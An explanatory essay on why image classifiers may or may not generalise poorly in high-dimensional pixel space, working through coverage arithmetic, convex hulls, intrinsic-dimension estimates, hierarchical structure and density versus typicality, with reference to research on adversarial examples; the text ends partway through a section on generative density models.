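# Why high-dimensional image inputs may generalise poorly when training data are sparse

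## What is the argument, and how much of pixel space can a training set cover?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers run it on a collection of labelled images called the training set. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a score for how wrong the outputs are. A network generalises when it also labels images outside the training set correctly.

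Networks that generalise well on ordinary photographs can fail on photographs that someone has altered very slightly, and some fail on blur or noise that hardly affects human recognition. One explanation is the size of the input. Images with more pixels occupy a space with more dimensions. Any training set leaves almost all of that space empty, and training does little to determine how a network behaves in the empty parts. If this is right, classifiers should become more reliable when developers give them coarser images. Some parts of this explanation are arithmetic, and others are guesses about how networks behave.

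### Images as points in a space

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for the intensities of red, green and blue. Listing these numbers row by row gives a vector, in which each position always holds the intensity of the same colour at the same pixel location. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used research dataset with ten classes and 50,000 training images, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each vector contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks that classify ordinary photographs, gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

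An image described by 3,072 numbers is a single point in a space with 3,072 axes, just as two numbers locate a point on a map. This space is called pixel space, and its number of axes is the ambient dimension. Two images share a pixel space only if they have the same number of pixels, according to the pattern-recognition site 37steps. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these values by 255, so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and every possible image lies inside the unit cube, whose sides have length 1.

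Two common measures of how far a change moves an image are the max norm (L∞), which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and Euclidean length (L2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. For CIFAR-10, the most common limit on the max norm is 8/255, about 0.031, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also use in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

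Two changes to an image can have almost the same Euclidean length but differ greatly in their largest coordinate change. Turning one black pixel white changes three coordinates by 1, so its Euclidean length is √3, or about 1.73. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates of a small image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, but moves each coordinate by only about 0.031. A person will spot the white dot at once and may well miss the other change. For comparison, two random points in the 3,072-dimensional unit cube are typically about 22.6 apart. In an image with 150,528 coordinates, shifting every coordinate by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 12.2.

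### Density, shifts and attacks

Statisticians treat training images as draws from a probability distribution over pixel space. The density at a point is the probability per unit volume there. It is comparatively high for natural-looking photographs of cats and close to zero for a screen of random coloured dots. A low-density region is a part of pixel space where the density is small, so training images are rare or absent. A lack of training images does not always mean that the density is low, because a finite sample also leaves out ordinary images, such as a cat photograph that nobody happened to collect.

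A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the inputs a network is trained on and that of the inputs it is used on, for example when a network trained on daylight photographs is used on photographs taken at night. A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that isn't designed to fool the network.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly in a direction chosen to make the network err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. They searched for the change to an image with the smallest Euclidean length that kept every pixel value between 0 and 1 and made the network return a wrong label of their choice. With AlexNet, an early network for photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The network labelled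 every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial image that researchers use. An altered image counts as adversarial if the network's answer for it differs from the network's answer for the original, from the correct answer for the altered image, or from the correct answer for the original. The three definitions are nearly equivalent when the network is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the image shows.

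In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security distinguish two dangers. Benign inputs that differ enough from the training data pose a safety risk, whose size depends on the network and above all on the quality of the data. The researchers are much more concerned about adversarial examples, because an attacker can compute them efficiently.

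Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under every change up to a stated size. Nobody can try every change, so evaluators run a set of strong attack programs and count the images that the network classifies correctly despite all of them. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might fool the network on more images. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

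The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on images altered to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), applied it to a network for handwritten digits. The network's error rate on adversarial examples from their one-step method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Four claims

The argument from empty space to fragile classifiers joins four claims:

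1. Every pixel adds dimensions to the input, one for each colour value.
2. A finite training set covers almost none of the resulting space.
3. A small change to an image moves it to a place where training has left the network's output unconstrained, and there the output may well be wrong.
4. Fine detail is where this happens, so coarser inputs, which lack the detail, are safer.

Pixels add dimensions by definition, and the share of the space that a training set covers can be calculated. The step from empty space to wrong answers, however, is a claim about how networks behave. It relies heavily on the idea that a network's output is "unconstrained" where there are no data. Standard training lowers the loss only at the training images, but the output elsewhere also depends on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the training algorithm. These factors might determine the output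 in regions where there are no data to do so.

The step to fine detail has a different gap. Fine detail means high spatial frequency, or brightness that varies rapidly across the image, but a vector of pixel values doesn't record which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the coordinates of every image in the same way would turn the photographs into static but leave every distance and volume in pixel space unchanged. An argument based only on distances and volumes therefore cannot show that fine detail in particular is the weak spot. That conclusion requires an additional fact about natural images or networks, for instance that networks rely on small local differences between pixels that people ignore.

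### From Bellman to deep learning

The oldest part of the argument comes from dynamic programming, a method for planning a sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" in connection with this method in 1957. The method needs a calculation for each possible state, and every added variable multiplies the number of states. If a grid has 100 points along a line, filling a square at the same spacing takes 10,000 points, and filling a ten-dimensional cube takes 10²⁰.

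Bellman used the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to describe the growth in computation. Statisticians later applied it to data, since the number of samples needed to keep a given spacing grows in the same way. They also saw benefits in high dimensionality, and the subtitle of Donoho's (2000) lecture *High-Dimensional Data Analysis* mentions both "curses and blessings".

In deep learning, the idea appears alongside the first adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues described as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. They also stated the assumption that these pockets violate, which is that a network will keep giving the right class a high probability within some small distance of a training image.

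A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compared networks to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on natural data but fails at points of low probability. Sutton and co-authors credit that paper with the low-probability explanation, but this is only partly right, because the paper's main thesis is that networks behave too much like linear functions. On this account, many tiny changes, each in the direction set by the network's weights, add up to a large change in output. This mechanism requires many dimensions but not empty space. Sutton and co-authors also mention a variant of the low-probability view by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), who stress the gap between the number of coordinates and the much smaller number of ways real images vary.

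Later versions of the argument emphasise different points. Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, ties vulnerability directly to resolution. Under assumptions about the shape of the regions a network assigns to each class, Dube derives that the expected Euclidean length of the smallest change that fools the network shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows. Berghoff and colleagues give the version a security engineer is likely to meet, which is that the input space is enormous, natural data occupy a very low-dimensional part of it, and most possible inputs never come up in training. AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples* compares, for lay readers, training such models perfectly to cracking thousands of random 20-character passwords.

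*Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest statement of how sparsity leads to error. It names two factors. Large regions of the input space contain no training data, so the shape of the network's scores there is unknown. Networks also have many redundant parameters, so they can learn different decision boundaries, the surfaces where the label switches from one class to another. Two boundaries can give nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images even if one is much closer to those images. This hypothesis is more careful than the popular version because it holds that sparsity causes errors only when the network is also flexible enough to learn a badly placed boundary.

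Two separate arguments support coarser inputs. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) starts from the linear explanation that small changes can add up to a large distortion when the input has many dimensions, so projecting the input onto a smaller subspace limits the damage. The defence assumes that there is a set of patterns in which each image needs only a few non-zero coefficients, since otherwise the projection would remove the picture along with the attack. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that ordinary training does nothing to discourage a network from using a high-frequency pattern that people overlook if it helps to predict the label. An experiment that shrinks images changes both the number of dimensions, which the first argument is about, and the amount of detail, which the second is about.

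In the most recent version of the argument, Salvatore and colleagues place the blame on the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", rather than on the data. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, so nearly any image lies close to it. On their account, the number that matters is the dimension of this set, which developers can reduce by training differently even though the number of pixels is fixed. They also report that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks whether high-dimensional geometry explains the adversarial examples found in practice, and answers "likely not by itself".

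### The coverage calculation

How much of pixel space a training set covers depends on how large a region around each image counts as covered. Suppose, generously, that each training image determines the correct output for every image that differs from it by at most 8/255 in each coordinate. Those images form a box centred on the training image, with sides of 16/255, about 0.063. In D dimensions, the box has volume (16/255)ᴰ. The unit cube has volume 1, so N boxes fill at most N × (16/255)ᴰ of it. The true share is smaller if boxes overlap or extend outside the cube.

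For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000 and D is 3,072. The base-10 logarithm of 16/255 is −1.2024, and multiplying it by 3,072 gives −3,693.8. Adding the logarithm of 50,000, which is 4.7, gives −3,689.1, so the boxes together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of the cube.

The same sum for 50,000 colour images of other sizes gives these limits:

| Image size | Dimensions | Largest possible share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
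| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁹⁹³ |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 10⁻⁹¹⁹ |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 10⁻²²⁶ |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 10⁻⁵³ |
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 × 1 | 3 | all of it |

The covered fraction stays tiny even with more images or larger boxes. A billion training images of 32 by 32 pixels would cover at most 10⁻³⁶⁸⁵ of the cube, and filling it would take more than 10³⁶⁹³ images. With boxes of half-width 1/4, which allow each colour value to move by a quarter of its full range in either direction, 50,000 images would still cover at most 10⁻⁹²⁰ of the cube.

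Real image files take only whole-number values, so the number of files may be a better measure than volume. A box contains at most 17 of the 256 levels in each coordinate, and the limit becomes roughly 10⁻³⁶¹³. Berghoff and colleagues similarly count the possible inputs to networks that take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image occupies 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2¹²⁰⁴²²⁴ possible inputs, a number with more than 362,000 digits.

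The claim that a training set covers almost none of pixel space is therefore true, and it remains true if the images are shrunk to any realistic size. Many objects are already hard to recognise at 8 by 8 pixels, and even then the boxes fill at most 10⁻²²⁶ of the cube. Fifty thousand boxes could fill the cube only if each picture were a single coloured pixel. If coarser inputs do make classifiers more reliable, this cannot be because the training set then covers the space.

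Coverage also does not separate the inputs that networks classify correctly from those they get wrong. Two different photographs will nearly always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one of 3,072 values, so the CIFAR-10 test images, apart from near-duplicates, lie outside every box, in the supposedly unconstrained part of the cube. Yet the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined labels 94.78% of the test images correctly.

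Networks can also fail close to training images. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits until it made no errors on its training set, then altered those same digits. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy on them to 0%. That distortion is nearly twice 8/255, so the altered digits may lie outside boxes of the size used here, but they are probably much nearer to a training image than most new digits are.

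A network can therefore be right about images far from its training set and wrong about images close to it, and the emptiness of pixel space cannot explain the difference. The structure of the images is a more likely explanation, since they vary in far fewer independent ways than they have coordinates.

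## Why do image models generalise at all from so few examples?

The coverage calculation used small boxes. The convex hull of the training set is a more generous measure of coverage because it also includes the space between training images. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training images, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Researchers often call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and many expect models to do worse at extrapolation.

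Test images nearly always lie outside the hull, yet networks classify most of them correctly.

### Outside the convex hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside it if N is below that threshold. For 3,072 dimensions, the threshold is about 10⁴⁵⁹ points.

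Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so the researchers also checked CIFAR, MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and ImageNet (more than a million photographs of many kinds of object). They described each image by a few random combinations of its pixel values and counted the test images inside the hull. With 10 combinations, between 81% and 89% were inside. With 30, the shares were 0% for MNIST, 15% for CIFAR and 22% for ImageNet. Adding more combinations cannot raise these shares, because an image inside the hull stays inside when some combinations are dropped. The researchers then used 30 features, which are numbers a network computes internally from an image, taken from a network trained on ImageNet. The shares, in the same order, were 14%, 0% and 1%.

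In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) used complete images and found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the convex hull of its training set, but not far from it. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was a Euclidean distance of about 3,500 from the hull, while two training images were 4,838 apart on average. Images with randomly shuffled pixels lay much farther from the hull.

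Image models remain accurate on images outside the convex hull of their training data because being outside is a weak condition. An image is outside if it is more extreme than every training image along at least one direction, and a 3,072-dimensional space has a vast number of directions. Along one direction fixed in advance, such as average brightness, a new image is almost never the most extreme. If it comes from the same distribution as 50,000 training images, the chance that it is brighter or darker than all of them is 2 in 50,001, or 0.004%. When a classifier adds up evidence from many such measurements, each one can therefore fall within the range seen in training, even if the combination is new.

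Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether a point lies inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will do on it. They sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. Yet a smooth quantity along a curve is easy to predict, because every new point soon has close neighbours on both sides.

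Generalisation depends on how the decision boundaries extend beyond the training data. Yousefzadeh trained small two-layer networks on points in a plane. Networks with up to 10 neurons could not separate the two classes. Networks with 30 neurons could, but different training procedures gave boundaries that diverged outside the hull. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, proved a related result for polynomial boundaries. Reshaping the boundary outside the hull while keeping it nearly fixed inside requires a polynomial of higher degree than separating the training points does. This spare capacity allows infinitely many extensions of the boundary, so the training procedure must produce a good one. Paknezhad and colleagues attributed badly placed boundaries to the same spare capacity, so it can help or harm generalisation.

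### What smoothness alone would cost

Statisticians have worked out how many examples a learner needs if it can assume only that the target is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar answers. Suppose the target is a function of d variables with s bounded derivatives, and the learner sees n noisy examples of it. In the worst case, even the best method has an expected squared error that shrinks only in proportion to

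n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^((2s+d)/(2s)) times as much data. With s = 1, meaning only that the function's slope is bounded, the multiplier is 2^(1+d/2). For d = 3,072 it is 2¹⁵³⁷, a number with 463 digits. The multiplier is lower for smoother functions, but a function would need 1,536 bounded derivatives to bring it down to 4.

This calculation assumes that every coordinate can vary independently, but the pixels of real images do not. For example, a picture of a plain disk on a plain background depends on five numbers: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. Such pictures form a curved five-dimensional surface in pixel space, however many pixels they have. Researchers assume that photographs similarly lie near a thin, curved region, which they call the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension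 is the number of independent ways images vary near a given image.

For data on a manifold, the intrinsic dimension replaces d in the rate. With an intrinsic dimension of 26, halving the squared error takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as much data, which is still a large increase but no longer an absurd one.

### How to estimate intrinsic dimension

Nobody can list every way photographs vary, so researchers infer the number of ways from the distances between images. Doubling the radius of a ball around a data point doubles the number of neighbours inside it if the data lie on a line, quadruples it if they lie on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ if they lie in d dimensions. Researchers can therefore infer d from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius.

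Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced this idea to two neighbours per point. Let r₁ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to the next nearest, and μ = r₂/r₁. If the density is constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. The ratio μ exceeds x when the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/x of the point. The probability of this is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, x⁻ᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension, and it does not depend on the density.

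Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the observed ratios to obtain d. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, give a version that fits on one line:

d ≈ n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ),

where n is the number of points and the logarithms are natural. Suppose five images each have their nearest neighbour at distance 10, and their second neighbours at 10.1, 10.3, 10.5, 10.8 and 12. The logarithms of the five ratios add up to 0.348, so the estimate is 5/0.348, or about 14. A shortcut in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) uses only the middle ratio, and log 2/log 1.05 also gives about 14. The same shortcut shows why high dimensions are hard to measure. On a flat sheet the middle ratio is about 1.41, in 26 dimensions it is 1.027,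 and in 3,072 dimensions it would be 1.0002.

Facco and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube as 14.09. They also sampled a plane with faint noise in 20 further directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points, but it rose with many more points because the neighbours were then so close together that the noise dominated. Di Noia and colleagues therefore warn that an intrinsic dimension quoted without its scale can mislead, and they propose a procedure that chooses a suitable neighbourhood for each point.

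Researchers also apply the method to features. *Twins* (2026) reports an estimate of about 15 for the features of SigLIP, a widely used image model that describes each image with 768 numbers.

### Intrinsic dimension in real and synthetic images

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) published the best-known measurements for images in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their estimator extends the one-line formula from two neighbours to k. They preferred it because the two-neighbour method gave implausible results on images. For example, it gave handwritten digits a higher dimension (15) than the photographs of CIFAR-100 (9). The ranges below cover four choices of k between 3 and 20.

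| Dataset | Contents | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 7–13 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 11–23 |
| CelebA | Faces | 9–26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 13–26 |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes | 22–37 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds of object | 26–43 |

For ImageNet, the estimate is thousands of times smaller than the ambient dimension of 150,528.

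Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on images whose intrinsic dimension they could control. They generated pictures of basenji dogs with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. They fixed all but 10 of the numbers at zero, so the pictures could vary in at most 10 ways. The estimates settled around 10.

They then trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, to tell synthetic basenjis from synthetic beagles. In one experiment they kept all pictures at 32 by 32 pixels and set the number of free inputs to BigGAN to 16, 32, 64 or 128. With more free inputs, the classifier needed more training pictures to reach a given test error. In another experiment they kept all 128 inputs free and resized the pictures to between 16 by 16 and 256 by 256 pixels. This raised the ambient dimension from 768 to 196,608 but hardly changed the number of training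 pictures needed.

This is good evidence that extra coordinates alone do not make ordinary generalisation harder. It is weaker evidence about real high-resolution photographs, because the resizing method only copied or dropped pixels. A better camera records texture and sensor noise that copied pixels lack, and these may add ways for images to vary. The researchers measured errors only on unaltered test pictures, so the experiment does not show whether more pixels make a network easier to attack.

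Experiments on other images mostly gave similar results. When Pope and colleagues replaced randomly chosen pixels of CIFAR-10 images with noise, classifiers needed more data, and broadly more as the number of noisy dimensions grew. Since the noise also hid parts of the picture, dimension may not be the only cause. They also scaled, shifted, rotated and slanted images of printed letters. Each added transformation raised the estimated dimension, and the amount of data needed broadly rose with it. The pattern was less consistent for pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all at 32 by 32 pixels. With few training images, some datasets with higher estimates were easier to learn than datasets with lower ones. Pope and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension matters, but that other properties do too.

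The intrinsic dimension estimates are probably too low. For 10,000 synthetic basenjis generated by BigGAN with all 128 inputs free, the estimator returned between 20 and 32, and it gave almost the same values with 64 free inputs. BigGAN might not use all its inputs, which would explain part of the gap. That explanation doesn't apply to the noise experiment, where noise in 2,560 dimensions guaranteed an intrinsic dimension of at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197. In high dimensions, it takes an enormous sample for points to have neighbours close enough to show how quickly volume grows. The figures of 26 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet are therefore better read as rough lower bounds. If the true figure for CIFAR-10 were 50, halving the squared error would take 67 million times as much data.

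### Why few dimensions are not enough

Even with only 26 dimensions, smoothness alone could not explain why image models generalise from so few examples. A learner that relied on smoothness and had 50,000 images would need 819 million to halve its squared error once, and more than 13 trillion to halve it twice. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) make the same point about ImageNet in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They take its dimension to be about 50 and its size about 10⁷ images. Learning a generic smooth function would require a number of images exponential in the dimension, and e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. They add that some older methods, which compare images only by distance, can also exploit smoothness and low dimension. Deep networks still beat these methods on many datasets.

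Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way preserves all distances between images, and therefore the intrinsic dimension, so it directly tests whether intrinsic dimension alone explains generalisation. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained one network to remove noise from 100,000 face images and another to do the same for those faces with shuffled pixels. The two tasks are equally easy in principle, since a perfect denoiser could undo the shuffle, clean the image and shuffle it again. In practice, the network trained on shuffled faces did much worse, so networks evidently depend on neighbouring pixels being related.

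Generalisation also depends on the labels, because two sets of images with the same intrinsic dimension can differ greatly in how finely their classes are intermixed. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared four datasets of ordinary images with seven of medical scans, such as brain MRI and chest X-rays. They trained six convolutional networks on two-class tasks, with 500 to 1,750 training images each. Within each group, test loss generally rose with intrinsic dimension. But at a similar dimension and the same training-set size, networks did much worse on the medical images.

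The proposed explanation is label sharpness. A dataset's label sharpness is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images from different classes, measured over a sample of 1,000 images, so it is high when two nearly identical images have different labels. It was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the ordinary ones. The difference makes sense, because a small tumour changes the correct label of a breast scan but very little of the image.

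Konz and Mazurowski derive that test loss should scale roughly as K × N^(−1/d), where K is the label sharpness, N the number of training images and d the intrinsic dimension. Sharper labels should therefore raise the loss by the same factor at every intrinsic dimension. This fits the higher losses on medical images, but it does not explain why the logarithm of the loss rose more steeply with dimension on those images. The researchers say that other differences between natural and medical images may contribute.

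They also attacked the networks with the one-step method of Goodfellow and co-authors. The attacks generally raised the loss more on datasets with sharper labels, with a correlation of 0.18 to 0.77 depending on the network and the size of the change to the image. The relationship is loose and based on only eleven datasets, but it suggests that vulnerability depends on the task as well as on input size.

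### Local and hierarchical structure

Convolutional networks have some knowledge of images built into their design. A typical filter in the first layer covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, or 27 numbers in a colour image. It applies the same 27 weights at each of about 900 positions in a 32 by 32 image. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer has a separate weight for each of the 3,072 inputs.

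Looking only at small patches, called locality, can greatly reduce the data a network needs. If the right answer is a sum of contributions from separate patches, the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of a patch rather than that of the whole image, as Cagnetta and colleagues note from earlier work. Using the same weights across the image, called weight sharing, lets a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner detect it in all the others. Neither is enough to recognise an object, because that depends on how distant parts fit together.

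Cagnetta and colleagues use their random hierarchy model, a family of artificial classification tasks, to study how networks could learn such combinations. Each class can appear as any of m different strings of s high-level features, much as a picture of a dog might consist of a head, a body and a background. Each of those features can appear as any of m strings of s smaller features, such as ears, eyes and a nose, and so on through L levels. The researchers choose these rules at random, and no string stands for two different features. Strings that stand for the same feature are called synonyms. The network has to work out the class from the lowest level alone, a string of d = sᴸ features.

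In their experiments, deep networks learned the task from about

n_c × mᴸ

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. The threshold for success was a test error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. With 10 classes, 10 synonyms per feature, strings of two and three levels, an input has eight features and there are 10⁸ possible inputs. The formula gives 10,000 examples. A fourth level doubles the length of the input to 16 features and raises the number of possible inputs to 10¹⁶, but the number of examples rises only to 100,000. Networks with just two layers did far worse. They needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, and so an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

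Deep networks can do this because synonyms, strings that stand for the same feature, occur equally often with each class, while strings that stand for different features generally do not. With few examples, chance variation hides this pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that the pattern becomes detectable at about n_c × mᴸ examples. At that point the networks began to succeed, and their inner layers started to respond in the same way to synonyms. Replacing each lowest-level string with the feature it stands for makes the input s times shorter, and the same step can then be repeated one level up.

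In another version of the task, low-level strings carried no information about the class by themselves. Deep networks performed close to chance on this version, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Depth therefore helps only if small parts of the input carry some information about the class by themselves.

The tasks satisfy neither of the usual assumptions about images. In some versions every possible string is a valid input, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and changing one feature can change the class, so the target isn't smooth. Hierarchical structure can thus make learning feasible without a low-dimensional manifold or a smooth target. Weight sharing made little difference in this model. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results, and in a simplified analysis weight sharing did not reduce the number of examples needed.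 It probably matters more for photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. The formula then gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images, comparable to the number modern networks need. The match is encouraging but loose, because the researchers chose plausible values rather than measuring them, and real photographs contain noise and ambiguity that the model leaves out.

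### Networks that learn the same function from different images

Kadkhodaie and colleagues asked how much the outcome of training depends on the particular images in the training set. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. These models use a denoiser, a network trained to recover a clean image from a noisy one. Learning to denoise perfectly at every noise level amounts to learning the probability density of the images, which is subject to the curse of dimensionality if the density can take any form.

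The researchers split a collection of 80-by-80-pixel face images into two sets with no image in common and removed near-duplicates. They trained one denoiser on each set and used both to generate pictures from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced pictures from its own training set. With 1,000, the results were distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the training images of either, although for some starting noise the faces still differed. Bedroom photographs and a different convolutional network gave similar results.

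This result is evidence that a network's output can be constrained even where there are no data. The two networks computed almost the same function on the noisy images they were given, so the architecture and the training algorithm must have determined what the data did not. However, the experiment covers only inputs that arise from random noise, whereas an attacker would search for inputs on which a network's output is wrong.

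In a preliminary test, the same researchers found that denoisers needed more training data for larger images. But going from 80 by 80 to 160 by 160 pixels required a much smaller increase in training images than going from 40 by 40 to 80 by 80, although each step quadruples the number of pixels. The researchers attribute this to fine detail taking less data to learn once the coarse content of an image is known. They enlarged the network along with the images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution.

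They also identified part of the networks' built-in bias. The trained denoisers describe each image with wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its smooth regions, and suppress whatever these patterns capture only weakly. This works well for photographs but less well for the disk pictures. When the noise is faint, an ideal denoiser would keep only the five directions in which the disks vary. The network found those five directions but also kept some wave-like patterns, and so removed less noise than it could have. Its bias is evidently towards a certain kind of picture, and not towards every set of pictures that varies in only a few directions.

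Other architectures may have different biases. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence that convolutional diffusion models are biased towards wave-like patterns, but a transformer, which processes an image as patches, did not appear to share this bias. Diffusion transformers also generate convincing pictures, so a bias towards wave-like patterns cannot be the only one that makes photographs learnable from limited data.

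## Do the inputs that models get wrong lie in low-density regions?

If empty space explains errors, the images that a classifier gets wrong should lie where the training distribution has low density. Researchers can test this, but "low density" can mean a small probability density, a small total probability or a position outside the data. These properties are very different in a space with thousands of dimensions.

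### Density, probability and support

Density is probability per unit volume, so a high-density region can still contain almost no samples if its volume is small enough. The support of a distribution is the set of points where samples can occur, and the density outside it is zero.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how far density and probability can diverge. Each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At a point x, the natural logarithm of the density is

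−(3,072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is therefore highest at the centre. But the average of ‖x‖² is 3,072, so samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre, and nearly all lie within 3 units of that distance. There the log density is 1,536 lower than at the centre, which makes the density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times smaller.

Even so, the chance that a sample lands within half that distance of the centre is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. Doubling the radius from 27.7 to 55.4 divides the density by about 10⁵⁰⁰ but multiplies the volume of the ball by about 10⁹²⁵.

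The shell that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate it with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it. If "low density" means far below the maximum, every ordinary sample from this distribution has low density.

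Whether an image lies outside the support depends on how one idealises the data. If photographs lay exactly on a manifold, the density in pixel space would be infinite on the manifold and zero everywhere else. The probability of a small ball around a data point shrinks with its radius r roughly as rᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension, a relationship that *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) makes exact. The ball's volume shrinks much faster, as rᴰ, where D is the ambient dimension, so the probability per unit volume grows without limit as r shrinks. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere in pixel space. Real cameras add some noise, so it is safer to ask how low an image's density is than whether the image lies outside the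 support.

### How generative models estimate density

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so researchers estimate it with generative models, which are networks trained to give the training images as high a density as possible. One such model, PixelCNN, goes through an image's colour values row by row. For each value, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible levels, given all the values before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual values gives the probability of the image.

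A flow, such as the model Glow, is an invertible function f that turns images into vectors with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The log density of an image is then

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where q is the Gaussian density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The second term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes volume near the image.

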